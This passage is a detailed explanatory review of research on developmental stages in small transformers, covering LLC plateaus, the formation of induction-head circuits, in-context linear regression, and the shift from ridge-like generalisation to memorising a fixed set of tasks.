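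The correction is imperfect because the ratio can rise even when both losses fall by the same amount. If each loss in the example above drops by 0.5, the score rises from 2 to 2.25. The 1,000 sequences are also mostly words and parts of words, so the score provides little information about common phrases that run across several words. It also can't show how the model predicts the last token. Hoogland and colleagues think that heads attending to the previous token may contribute, because some first-layer heads began to attend to it more during LM2. In the same stage, the heads that later form the induction circuit start to read from one another's output, before that circuit has any measurable effect on predictions.

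### The same switch in a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version of the language model, with 3,091,336 weights. Induction heads of the usual kind need two layers, so this model can't form them. Its early development was still very similar to the two-layer model's. At step 900, its bigram score reached its minimum, the positional embedding began to improve its predictions noticeably, and its n-gram scores suddenly began to rise.

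The two models therefore made the same switch at the same checkpoint, although most of the analysis used checkpoints 100 steps apart, which could hide a small difference in timing. The agreement suggests that the second layer isn't needed for the switch.

The two models' LLC curves agree less closely. The plateau at step 900 is the first in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model. The one-layer model's first plateau comes at about step 400, after which its estimated LLC falls until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely, and they do not link the plateau at step 400 to any change in behaviour.

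Sampler settings may account for part of the difference. For the one-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues used a localization strength of 300 instead of 100, and a step size three times as large. With the stronger localization, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of about 13.8, rather than about 4.6, to contribute half of its theoretical value. The same geometry therefore contributes differently to the two curves. Estimates for both models at the same settings would show whether the extra plateau depends on the sampler settings.

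The switch at step 900 falls on a plateau in both models, which supports the idea that plateaus can coincide with real changes in a model. However, a plateau's place in the sequence doesn't identify the behaviour that changes. The first plateau marks the end of bigram learning in the two-layer model, but in the one-layer model the first plateau is at step 400 and bigram learning ends at step 900. In both models, three changes coincide with the plateau at step 900, so it can't be assigned to just one of them.

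Hoogland and colleagues suggest that their small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because individual bigrams are much rarer with a larger one. By step 900, the model had trained on about 92 million tokens. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens has 25 million possible pairs, which gives nearly four tokens of training text for each pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion, which gives about one token of text for every 27 pairs. These averages are only a rough guide, because real text uses a small fraction of the possible pairs very often, but a model with the larger vocabulary would probably take longer to learn its rarer bigrams and might already be learning longer sequences by then. Some bigrams would also disappear, because words that the smaller vocabulary splits, such as "about", would be single tokens.

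### Has this order appeared elsewhere?

Elhage and colleagues had already found a similar order by comparing trained models of different depths. Models with no attention layers can only learn bigrams, one-layer attention-only models combine bigrams with skip-trigrams, and induction heads appear once there are two layers. Hoogland and colleagues credit this analysis to a later paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), but it is in the earlier one.

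A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens in which the first can be anywhere earlier in the text. If "keep" has appeared and the current token is "in", an attention head can attend to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". Separate parts of the head determine where it attends and which tokens it makes more likely, so a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" will also mistakenly raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

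LM2 corresponds only loosely to the one-layer step in this sequence. The n-gram score uses adjacent tokens, so it doesn't measure skip-trigrams with a gap. It would also miss what Elhage and colleagues found in most heads of their one-layer models, which largely copied earlier tokens to places where they might plausibly recur. But a few heads attended mainly by position, for example to the current or previous token. When a head attends to the previous token, a skip-trigram becomes an ordinary trigram, so the same mechanism could produce both.

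Comparing trained models also doesn't show the order in which a single model learns. Olsson and colleagues provide some evidence about that order. In their small models, the loss curves of deeper networks stayed close to the one-layer network's until induction heads formed. Their vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so this early similarity isn't limited to small vocabularies.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled experiment in *Birth of a Transformer*. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer on Markov chains, sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. Each sequence mixed bigrams shared across the training data with bigrams specific to that sequence. The model learned the shared bigrams quickly and developed an induction head for the others more slowly. The language model follows the same order, learning bigrams in LM1 and forming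 induction heads later.

Hoogland and colleagues also compare their stages with those in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024), but the resemblance is weaker. That study trained transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three possible tokens, so there was no shared bigram table to memorise. A two-layer transformer first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence so far. After a long period of slow improvement, it switched abruptly to using the bigrams in the sequence. To do this, it has to find earlier occurrences of the current token and count what followed them, which is what an induction head does. One-layer transformers never made the switch. This bigram phase is therefore closer to the language model's induction heads than to LM1, and the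 main similarity between the two studies is that simpler predictions come first.

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether learning the unigram solution first helped their model reach the bigram solution. When they changed the training data so that single-token frequencies were no use for prediction, the model learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau. The unigram solution therefore seems to have delayed the bigram solution in their task. The equivalent test for LM1 would need training text without useful bigram statistics, which is difficult to construct from English. It therefore remains unclear whether learning bigrams first helps the language model form induction heads or delays them.

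## How closely do stage boundaries match the formation of induction heads?

The stage boundaries match the formation of induction heads only loosely. The language model's induction heads begin to work during LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000), when the model's in-context learning also improves. But these heads belong to a circuit, a group of components that work together. The circuit's parts develop over three stages, from LM2 to LM4, so no single boundary marks its formation.

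### The two-head circuit

Hoogland and colleagues illustrate the circuit with the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". During LM3 and LM4, the model gets better at predicting the name when it has already appeared in the text.

Suppose "Dursley" appeared a hundred tokens ago and the model has just read "D" and "urs" again. Two attention heads in different layers combine to predict "ley":

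1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in layer 1 attends to the token before it, "urs", and adds a trace of "urs" to the vector for "ley".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in layer 2 searches the earlier positions for a trace of "urs" and finds it at the first "ley".
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies its token to the output, which makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

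An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position. In this circuit, the query comes from the current token, "urs", and the matching key comes from what the previous-token head wrote at "ley". The circuit needs two layers because, without the first, the vector at "ley" would contain nothing about "urs" for the query to match.

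The induction head circuit applies the same rule to any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues contrast this with a fixed table of n-gram statistics, which can only complete sequences that were common in training.

Hoogland and colleagues' model has two previous-token heads, 1:2 and 1:5 (layer:head), and two induction heads, 2:7 and 2:8, whereas the idealised circuit has one of each. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) identifies the same four heads and adds a fifth, 1:6, which attends to the current token.

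### Four measurements

The previous-token score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token immediately before the current one. Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, measured this share at the last token of each, and took the average. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by recognising familiar pairs.

The prefix-matching score measures the search in layer 2. It uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence contains a token A exactly twice, once in each half, and a token B exactly once, directly after the first A. The score is the average attention from the second A to B. Hoogland and colleagues' appendix describes it as attention to the first A, but that would miss induction heads, which attend to the token that followed it. The appendix credits the score to Olsson and colleagues, whose induction heads attend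 to B, so the description is probably a wording error.

The K-composition score measures how strongly an induction head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes:

K = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

The matrix W_OV describes what the first-layer head writes for a given token vector, and W_QK describes how the second-layer head compares queries with keys. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if nothing the first-layer head writes affects the second-layer head's keys. Two heads with unrelated weights would score about 0.06, because random directions in a 256-dimensional space overlap slightly. The calculation uses only the weights, so it can reveal a connection before it has any visible effect.

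The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 100,000 validation sequences. If the loss is 3.2 at the 50th token and 2.9 at the 500th, the score is −0.3. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context, but the score doesn't change if both losses fall by the same amount. It also doesn't indicate which mechanism produced the gain.

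Olsson and colleagues chose these two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" for models that read 512 tokens, and report that other choices led to the same conclusions. Hoogland and colleagues' model reads 1,024 tokens, so the 500th token is only about halfway through its input.

None of the four scores directly tests copying, the last step of the circuit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) test it in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* by calculating how much each head's output raises the score of the correct next token. In their models, this measure and prefix matching rose at about the same time, so the lack of a copying test probably has little effect on estimates of when induction heads form.

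### The order of events

| Stage | Steps | Changes in the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | K-composition between the future induction heads and first-layer heads starts to rise near the beginning. Some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token. |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | The previous-token scores of 1:2 and 1:5 rise. |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | These scores continue to rise. The prefix-matching scores of 2:7 and 2:8 rise, and the in-context learning score drops. |
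| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change identified. |

The connections between layers are broad at first and become more selective. In LM2, the future induction heads begin to read from several first-layer heads, including one that never becomes part of the circuit. In LM3 and LM4, they keep reading from the two previous-token heads, while their K-composition scores with other first-layer heads fall.

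It may seem odd that the second layer starts reading from the first before the first has anything useful to offer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler transformer. Their model sees a list of items, each followed by its label, and then has to give the label of one of the items. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as weights that start at zero, training changes only 19 independent quantities. Three of these make up an induction head. With the other 16 held at zero, the three always emerge in the same order:

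1. The output layer learns to copy what attention retrieves. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, and since this includes the correct label, copying it is better than predicting nothing.
2. The second layer learns to match. Untrained first-layer attention also takes an average, over all the tokens so far. An item makes up a larger share of that average at its own label than at any later one, which gives the second layer a weak signal to match on.
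3. The first layer learns to attend to the previous token. The other two parts are already in place, so any improvement here immediately lowers the loss, and this part forms quickly.

This order appears to contradict the one in the language model, where previous-token scores rise in LM3 and prefix matching follows in LM4. But Muşat and colleagues describe the order in which weights grow, whereas the prefix-matching score measures attention. A second layer with the right weights still can't attend to the right place until the first layer supplies a clear signal. The closest equivalent to their second-layer weight is the K-composition score, which rises in LM2, before the previous-token scores of heads 1:2 and 1:5. The two orders are therefore compatible, although Muşat and colleagues' model has one head per layer and isn't trained on natural text. In natural text, attending to the previous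 token also helps predict n-grams, so training favors it in the first layer regardless of induction.

### Does a boundary mark induction heads?

Which stage boundary matches the formation of induction heads depends on which part of the circuit we take as the sign of one. The boundary is step 900 if we use K-composition, step 6,500 if we use previous-token attention, and step 8,500 if we use prefix matching. If we count the circuit as formed only when it is finished, the best candidate is step 17,000. Previous-token scores are in the middle of their rise at step 8,500, so that boundary doesn't cleanly separate the formation of previous-token heads from that of induction heads.

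Of these signs, prefix matching is the most specific. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show why previous-token attention alone isn't enough to identify an induction head. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains and separately tracked previous-token attention in the first layer and induction matching in the second. With a large set of chains, the loss plateaued, then dropped abruptly as the model entered a phase in which both were strong. With a small set, the model memorised the chains and learned to recognise which one it was reading. Its first layer still came to attend to the previous token, but its second layer never developed induction matching.

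The rise during LM3 could therefore have served some other purpose. Hoogland and colleagues identified heads 1:2 and 1:5 as part of the induction circuit from their composition scores with the heads that later became induction heads. An observer at step 8,500 would have had weaker grounds for calling LM3 the first half of induction-head formation.

The evidence for the match is visual. Hoogland and colleagues plot each score over training next to the stages and conclude that the changes "roughly coincided" with them. They don't measure how close the agreement is or how often it would arise by chance. Some stages are long, which makes agreement more likely. LM2 ends at seven times the step number where it begins, so many gradual changes would fall inside it.

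Aoyama and colleagues date induction heads more exactly. They fit three straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score among a model's heads: a flat stretch, a steep rise and a plateau. They define the emergence point as the place where the first two segments meet. Fitting each score in the language model the same way would give the number of steps between its onset and the nearest stage boundary. Repeating this over several training runs would show whether the boundary and the onset move together.

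Hoogland and colleagues chose their metrics to detect structures that earlier work had found in the same architecture. The comparison can therefore show that known changes fall within certain stages, but not that they are the most important changes in those stages. In the method's favour, the boundaries come from the LLC curve alone, without any information about attention heads. The curve also separates LM3 from LM4, whereas Olsson and colleagues describe the formation of induction heads as one phase change.

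Even if a stage boundary coincided exactly with the formation of induction heads, that wouldn't show that the two have a common cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly notes that disabling an induction head in a finished model can show that the model needs the head for in-context learning at that point, but not that in-context learning arose because the circuit formed. Olsson and colleagues addressed this by changing how the circuit forms. Their "smeared key" modification builds the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention calculation, so the circuit can form within a single layer. When this modification shifted the timing of induction head formation, the timing of in-context learning shifted too.

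A similar experiment could test the stage boundaries. If the plateau at step 6,500 depends on previous-token heads, it should move or disappear in a model that doesn't need them. Hoogland and colleagues report no such experiment and leave causation to future work.

### Timing in other models

Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning developed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The small language model trains on 102,400 tokens per step, so stage LM4 comes somewhat earlier, from about 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens.

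By another comparison, its induction heads are late. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the emergence point to 35 models with between 50 million and about 7 billion weights:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per step and C is the number of tokens in each. The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed emergence points, measured in tokens, and model size makes no significant difference. For the language model, where B = 100 and C = 1,024, the formula puts emergence at about 1,400 steps. This is early in LM2, and LM4 starts after six times as many steps. A separate fit for when a model starts completing repeated pairs correctly gives about 3,100 steps, still in LM2.

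Several differences could explain the delay. Aoyama and colleagues' models have MLPs and a vocabulary about ten times larger, and they note that vocabulary size probably affects timing. The language model is also far smaller than any model they used for the fit, so the formula may not apply to it. The step numbers of LM3 and LM4 are specific to this training setup, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other transformers develop the same way.

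Simplified tasks aren't a reliable guide to timing either. Muşat and colleagues prove that the time until an induction head emerges in their model grows with the square of the number of item–label pairs in the context. But Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads emerge after fewer steps in natural text when contexts are longer. They suggest that longer contexts make the right token harder to find, but that in language modelling, the additional text per step and repeated pairs outweigh this difficulty.

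The split between LM3 and LM4 may also be specific to the setting. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that in a simple copying task, an induction circuit with the same two parts emerges in a single learning phase. There, attending to the previous token has little use except as part of the circuit, so there is less reason for it to develop first. This might explain the difference, but testing this would require estimating the LLC throughout training on the copying task.

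*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) suggests that the learning behind a sudden rise in induction scores can be much more gradual. The study looked for the training samples that most influenced the formation of induction heads. Induction scores jumped within a short window, but the influential samples were spread evenly over training. Inserting influential samples from earlier or later stages into the window promoted induction heads more than inserting random samples did. The heads also continued to develop when 95% of the window's samples were masked.

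The study concludes that training builds steadily towards induction heads until a threshold triggers the visible jump. The early rise in K-composition in the language model fits this account. If this account is right, a boundary near the jump marks when the circuit starts to affect attention and predictions, but gives little information about when the model learned what it needed to form the circuit.

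### LM5 and changes without a boundary

LM5 lasts from step 17,000 to 50,000, two-thirds of training, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure or behaviour to associate with it. The slope of the LLC curve suggests that the stage could be divided further, but they draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are so noisy late in training.

The model's loss still falls almost as much in LM5 as in LM4, enough to raise the probability it gives to the correct token by about 40% on a typical prediction, but the estimated LLC rises only about a fifth as much. Either this improvement consists of many small changes, or it includes a larger one that the metrics didn't cover.

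Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to appear between plateaus. They also say that their list of developments isn't exhaustive, so a stage may contain changes they didn't look for.

These limits are reasonable for a first study of two models, but together they make the link between stages and changes hard to refute. A known change with no plateau near it may have been too small to produce one, and a stage with no known change may contain one that researchers haven't found yet. A stricter test would define in advance what counts as a large change, without using the LLC, and then measure what fraction of these changes occur near stage boundaries. The fall in loss alone wouldn't work as the definition, since it would rank LM5 above LM3.

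Such a test could include a gradual change seen in larger models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks two kinds of attention head in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rise sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads, which help a model work out a task from a few examples in its input, appear at around step 16,000 and strengthen slowly until the end of training. The models' accuracy on such tasks starts to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising throughout training.

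There is no evidence that the small language model develops function-vector heads in LM5. But none of Hoogland and colleagues' metrics would detect them directly, and such a slow, steady change might not produce a plateau.

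## What does the regression transformer learn in each stage?

The regression transformer first learns to answer zero for every input (LR1, steps 0 to 1,000). It then learns to work out each sequence's hidden rule from the examples in the sequence (LR2, steps 1,000 to 40,000). During LR3 and LR4 (steps 40,000 to 320,000), it gets slightly better on ordinary sequences but worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Its behaviour hardly changes in LR5, which covers the rest of training.

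### A sequence written out

Suppose the hidden task is t = (1, −2, 0.5, 0). A training sequence could then begin like this:

| Example | Input x | t · x | Noise | Answer y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1, −1, 0.3) | −2.0 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.5) | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 3 | (2, 0.5, 0, −1) | 1.0 | unknown | to predict |

The transformer receives each x and each y as a list of five numbers. The first position is for y and the other four are for x, so the first input becomes (0, 0.5, 1, −1, 0.3) and its answer becomes (−1.7, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model's prediction at each x is the first number of its output there.

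At the third input, the model has two examples and four unknown coefficients, so infinitely many rules fit. Ridge regression is the optimal method for this data. It balances fitting the examples against keeping the coefficients small, because small coefficients are more probable when tasks come from a Gaussian. Here it would estimate t as (0.08, −0.82, 0.56, −0.88) and predict 0.62, while the answer without noise is 1.0.

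### LR1: the best answer without context

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the average square of the model's predictions to see when the model learned that zero is the best guess without examples. The average fell during LR1 and reached a minimum of 0.1 slightly after the stage ended. That minimum is below the noise variance of 0.125 and far below the average square of the true answers, 4.125.

If the model's predictions are unrelated to the answers, the loss is 4.125 plus the average squared prediction. Shrinking the predictions therefore lowers the loss, even though the model has learned nothing about any particular task. The loss falls by a modest 0.32 during LR1, which is consistent with the predictions shrinking in this way.

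The average squared prediction reaches only a temporary minimum, as the bigram score does at the end of LM1. It has to rise as the regression transformer improves, because a model that knew every task exactly would have an average squared prediction of 4.

If the tasks didn't average to zero, the best guess without context would be the average task applied to the input. To test whether models learn this guess or just predict zero, Hoogland and colleagues trained them on fixed sets of 16, 256, 4,096, 65,536 and about a million tasks, since the average of a finite set is never exactly zero. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from zero and from the average task's predictions. At their closest, all five models' predictions came nearer to the average task's than to zero, so they describe LR1 as learning the task prior.

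The smallest set provides most of the evidence. For M random tasks in four dimensions, the expected squared distance between the two candidate predictions is 4/M, which is 0.25 for 16 tasks, 0.016 for 256, and about four millionths for the largest set, where the two predictions are practically identical. The models in this check also had a higher maximum learning rate than the main model, and Hoogland and colleagues had accidentally left out the matrix that normally follows each attention layer. The check therefore supports a general tendency to learn the average task first, but it isn't a direct test of the main model.

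The evidence from larger networks is weaker. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on an eight-dimensional version of the problem. They found an early plateau in the LLC curves except when the number of tasks was very small, and they suggest that this plateau may correspond to a simple predictor that ignores context. The lack of a plateau makes sense in the extreme case of a single task, because the average task is then the correct one and the examples add no information.

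### LR2: learning from examples

In LR2, the model starts to use the examples, and its loss falls by 2.21, more than half the loss of a model that always answers zero. Some attention heads also settle into regular patterns. At the y positions, one head attends to the previous token, which is the matching x. This could help the model connect each answer with its input.

Hoogland and colleagues follow the change with two in-context learning scores:

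first score = loss at the 4th prediction − loss at the 1st

second score = loss at the 8th prediction − loss at the 4th

As with the language model, a more negative score means a larger benefit from context. The first score is meant to measure how well the model locates the task, and the second is meant to measure how well it then refines its estimate by averaging out noise.

Hoogland and colleagues divide the sequence at the fourth prediction because the task has four dimensions. They argue that three examples would be enough to identify the task if the answers had no noise and the tasks and inputs all had length 1. Strictly, three examples give three equations in four unknowns, which leave a line of possible tasks, and knowing the task's length usually narrows this to two points. The tasks in the experiment also vary in length, with a squared length that averages 4 and has a standard deviation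 of about 2.8.

By the fourth prediction, the model has therefore seen too few examples to determine the task. The three examples give no information about one direction of t, which alone adds 1 to the expected squared error. Even the best method has an expected error of at least 1.125, including the noise. By the eighth prediction, ordinary least squares, which finds the rule with the smallest squared error on the seven examples, would reduce the expected error to 0.375. A large part of the gain in the second score thus comes from finding the missing direction, not from averaging out noise.

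Early in LR2, the first score begins to improve while the second gets worse. Hoogland and colleagues interpret this as the model temporarily becoming worse at later predictions. The rise in the second score isn't enough to show this, because the score also rises when the fourth prediction improves faster than the eighth. For example, if the loss fell from 4.1 to 3.5 at the fourth prediction and from 4.1 to 3.7 at the eighth, the score would rise from 0 to +0.2 even though both predictions had improved. In either case, the model's first method of using examples helps early predictions more than late ones.

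The second score later recovers and levels off at around step 23,000, while the first keeps improving until the end of training. The first prediction has no examples to use, so its loss can't fall much below that of answering zero. A better first score therefore means a lower loss at the fourth prediction. For the second score to stay constant, the loss at the eighth must fall by the same amount. The model is thus still getting better at the eighth prediction after step 23,000, but the additional benefit of the later examples has stopped growing. Hoogland and colleagues instead describe the model as no longer getting better at later examples.

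### LR3 and LR4: larger inputs and larger tasks

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss falls by only 0.12. Hoogland and colleagues looked for other changes by testing the model on unusual sequences, in which they scaled either the inputs or the tasks and drew the other as usual. A setting g controls the scale, with g = 1 for ordinary training data.

After step 23,000, the model improved steadily on scaled tasks, but between about steps 75,000 and 130,000 it got worse on scaled inputs with g above 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Since it was still improving on ordinary sequences, Hoogland and colleagues describe it as beginning to "overfit" to its input distribution. The model becomes more specialised in inputs of the size it usually receives. It isn't memorising training examples, the usual sense of overfitting, because every batch contains new sequences.

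Carroll and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the original study, summarise this result differently, writing that the model loses performance on rare tasks of high magnitude. In the original tests, performance worsened on large inputs but kept improving on large tasks.

The ridge formula suggests why the two tests could diverge. For a one-dimensional task and a single example, the ridge estimate of the task is

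t̂ = xy / (x² + 0.125)

If the task doubles, so does y, and the estimate doubles as it should. If the input x doubles, y also doubles, but the task stays the same. The numerator quadruples, so the denominator has to grow nearly as much to keep the estimate about right. A network that has learned this division only for ordinary values of x² could therefore handle large tasks but fail on large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a transformer with layer normalization may not respond to a larger y so simply.

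It is harder to tell how extreme the problematic inputs are. In the appendix's formula, g is the variance of each coordinate, which would make inputs √g times as large as usual. But Hoogland and colleagues divide the loss by g² to compare different scales, which would be natural if g multiplied the inputs themselves.

| Meaning of g | Typical size of inputs at g = 3.2 | Share of training inputs at least this large |
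|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.8 times normal | About 1.3% |
| Multiplier | 3.2 times normal | About 4 in 100 million |

Under the first reading, the model gets worse on sequences of inputs that regularly appear individually in its training data. Under the second, only about 40 of the billion or so inputs in that data would be of this kind. In both cases a whole sequence of them would be extremely rare, so the deterioration has almost no effect on the training loss.

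These tests don't distinguish LR3 from LR4. The deterioration starts about halfway through LR3 and ends near the boundary between the stages, at step 126,000. Hoogland and colleagues report no new behaviour for most of LR4, which lasts 194,000 steps. They tell the two stages apart by changes inside the network, where many layer normalization weights shrink to nearly zero, first at the output and then in earlier layers.

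### LR5

In LR5, the loss falls only slightly and performance on scaled inputs stays roughly constant. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a plain-language summary of the work, calls this stage "final convergence".

The training schedule could explain the lack of change. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rises until step 250,000 and then falls linearly to almost zero, so the network would stop changing much by the end of LR5 even if it had more to learn. The schedule doesn't explain why LR5 starts at step 320,000, where the learning rate is still about 72% of its peak and keeps falling at the same pace.

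### Changes inside the stages

The scaled-input tests suggest a different division of training from the LLC curve.

| Steps | Stage | Predictions on scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–4,000 | LR2 | Shrink rapidly towards zero, for inputs both larger and smaller than usual |
| 4,000–23,000 | LR2 | Recover for g below about 32, with little change beyond that |
| 23,000–80,000 | LR2 and LR3 | Move closer to zero for g above about 32 |
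| 75,000–130,000 | LR3 | Move away from zero on extreme inputs, and get worse for g above about 3.2 |

In the first of these periods, the model is learning to use the examples in ordinary sequences, but its answers on unusual, scaled sequences become more like the zero prediction it made in LR1.

Only the last change, at about step 130,000, ends near a stage boundary. The response to extreme inputs keeps moving in the same direction before and after the boundary at step 40,000. On ordinary data, however, the steep fall in loss ends at that boundary.

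The LLC curve shows signs of some of the other changes. In an earlier version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues loosened the flatness requirement for plateaus and found four more candidate boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. Those at 23,000 and 80,000 match changes on scaled inputs, and the one at 23,000 also matches the levelling-off of the second in-context learning score. The match at 7,500 is poor, because the corresponding behaviour changes at about step 4,000. Checkpoint spacing can't explain the difference, since neighbouring checkpoints were only about 15% apart in step number at that point. There is no reported change in behaviour to match the boundary at 220,000.

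Two matches out of four are some evidence that near-plateaus are informative. But the stricter tolerance excludes all four, and the agreement would be less convincing if the tolerance were chosen after looking at the behaviour. A fairer test would fix the tolerance on one training run and check whether the extra boundaries line up with changes in behaviour on others.

The curve is also likely to miss changes like these because the estimated LLC is a single number for the whole network. It levels off only when all the changes affecting it stop or cancel out. Around step 23,000, the additional benefit of later examples stops growing, but the model is still improving at early ones. If both kinds of learning raise the estimate, the curve would become less steep when one ends, but it wouldn't flatten.

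The sampler measures the loss on ordinary sequences, where extremely large inputs almost never occur. A change in how the network handles such inputs can affect the estimate only if the same change in the weights also affects ordinary predictions. The scaled-input tests therefore provide separate evidence, but we shouldn't expect every change they reveal to have its own plateau.

There is also no strong theoretical reason to expect in-context regression to appear in a single step. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* analyses gradient descent on the same kind of problem in a simplified attention layer. When a single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, training has only two fixed points (settings where the gradient is zero), which leaves little room for intermediate steps. The paper treats separate matrices as a different case that is closer to practice.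 The regression transformer has separate matrices as well as MLPs, so it could learn in context through more steps than the single-matrix model.

LR2 is the main difficulty for anyone using the stages to decide which checkpoints to study. Comparing the model at steps 1,000 and 40,000 would show that it had learned to do regression from examples, but would miss the early period in which the second score got worse and the temporary shrinking of predictions on moderately scaled inputs.

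## Why does a general regression method appear and then give way to memorised tasks?

A transformer trained on a fixed set of regression tasks often learns a general method first and later switches to one that relies on memorising the tasks. Memorising the tasks allows more accurate predictions on the training data, which explains the eventual switch. It is harder to explain why the less accurate general method appears at all. One answer is that the general method is less complex, as measured by the LLC, and that low complexity matters more than low loss early in training. Another is that gradient descent builds it faster.

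The regression transformer in the previous section can't make this switch, because each of its training sequences has a new task. Carroll and colleagues trained similar models on a fixed list of M tasks, where M is the task diversity. Every sequence still has fresh inputs and noise, so a model can memorise the tasks but not the answers.

### Ridge and dMMSE

Both methods estimate the task from the examples so far and predict the next answer as t̂ · x, where t̂ is the estimate and x is the new input. They assume different sets of possible tasks.

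The ridge solution, as in the previous section, assumes that tasks come from a Gaussian distribution, so it allows any task. With several coefficients, its estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the inputs so far, Y lists their answers, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

The dMMSE solution (short for discrete minimum mean squared error) allows only the M training tasks. It weights each one by how well it fits the examples and takes the average:

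t̂ = Σ pₘtₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The first sum runs over the M tasks, and the sum in the exponent runs over the examples.

Suppose the tasks are single numbers, the training list contains only +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The model has seen one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.6. The ridge estimate is 0.6/1.125, or about 0.53. dMMSE weights each task by how well it fits the example. Task +1 has an error of 0.4 and gets a weight of exp(−0.64), while task −1 has an error of 1.6 and gets exp(−10.24). The first weight is about 15,000 times the second, so the dMMSE estimate is 1.00.

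If the true task is +1, dMMSE is almost exactly right after one example, and ridge is off by nearly half. But ridge does better on a new task. If the true task is 0.5 and ten examples at x = 1 have answers that average 0.5, ridge gives 0.49 and dMMSE still gives 1.00. More examples don't correct this, because they raise the probability dMMSE assigns to the wrong task.

For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as M grows, because a larger sample of tasks from a Gaussian more closely resembles the Gaussian.

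### Models with different numbers of tasks

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 of their 2.65-million-weight transformers for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each with 16 examples of an eight-dimensional task. Task diversity (M) ranged from 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one further model received a new task in every sequence (M = ∞). All the models started from the same initial weights. Each longer list of tasks contained the shorter ones, so every finite-M model trained on the same first task.

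Carroll and colleagues measured each model's loss on new tasks throughout training to see which method it was using. For models trained on M = 16 to 128 tasks, this loss fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. They call this pattern transient ridge, and Panwar and colleagues had seen it in 2024. Models trained on only a few tasks went to dMMSE more or less directly, with a partial dip in the loss at M = 6 and 8. From M = 362 upwards, the models approached ridge and stayed there. The models with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two methods, and their training loss was still falling very slowly.

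Carroll and colleagues define a model's critical time as the step at which its loss on new tasks is lowest. Multiplying the critical time by 1,024 and dividing by M gives the average number of training sequences per task up to that point.

| Tasks (M) | Critical time (steps) | Sequences per task by then | Method at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 | dMMSE |
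| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | 80,000 | Ridge |

Between M = 16 and M = 256, the critical time rises more than elevenfold, but the number of sequences per task shows no clear trend. This is roughly what we would expect if a model needed a certain amount of exposure to each task before memorisation began to help. The comparison is only approximate, because the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps. It was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so later steps could change the weights much more. Each M also had only one run, and some neighbouring values of M have very different critical times, such as 3,300 at M = 46 and 9,200 at M = 64.

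### Joint trajectory PCA

The loss on new tasks shows that a model has become worse at generalising, but not how its predictions on familiar tasks have changed. Carroll and colleagues used a method they call joint trajectory PCA to compare those predictions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, so a plot of two or three directions can summarise data with thousands of dimensions.

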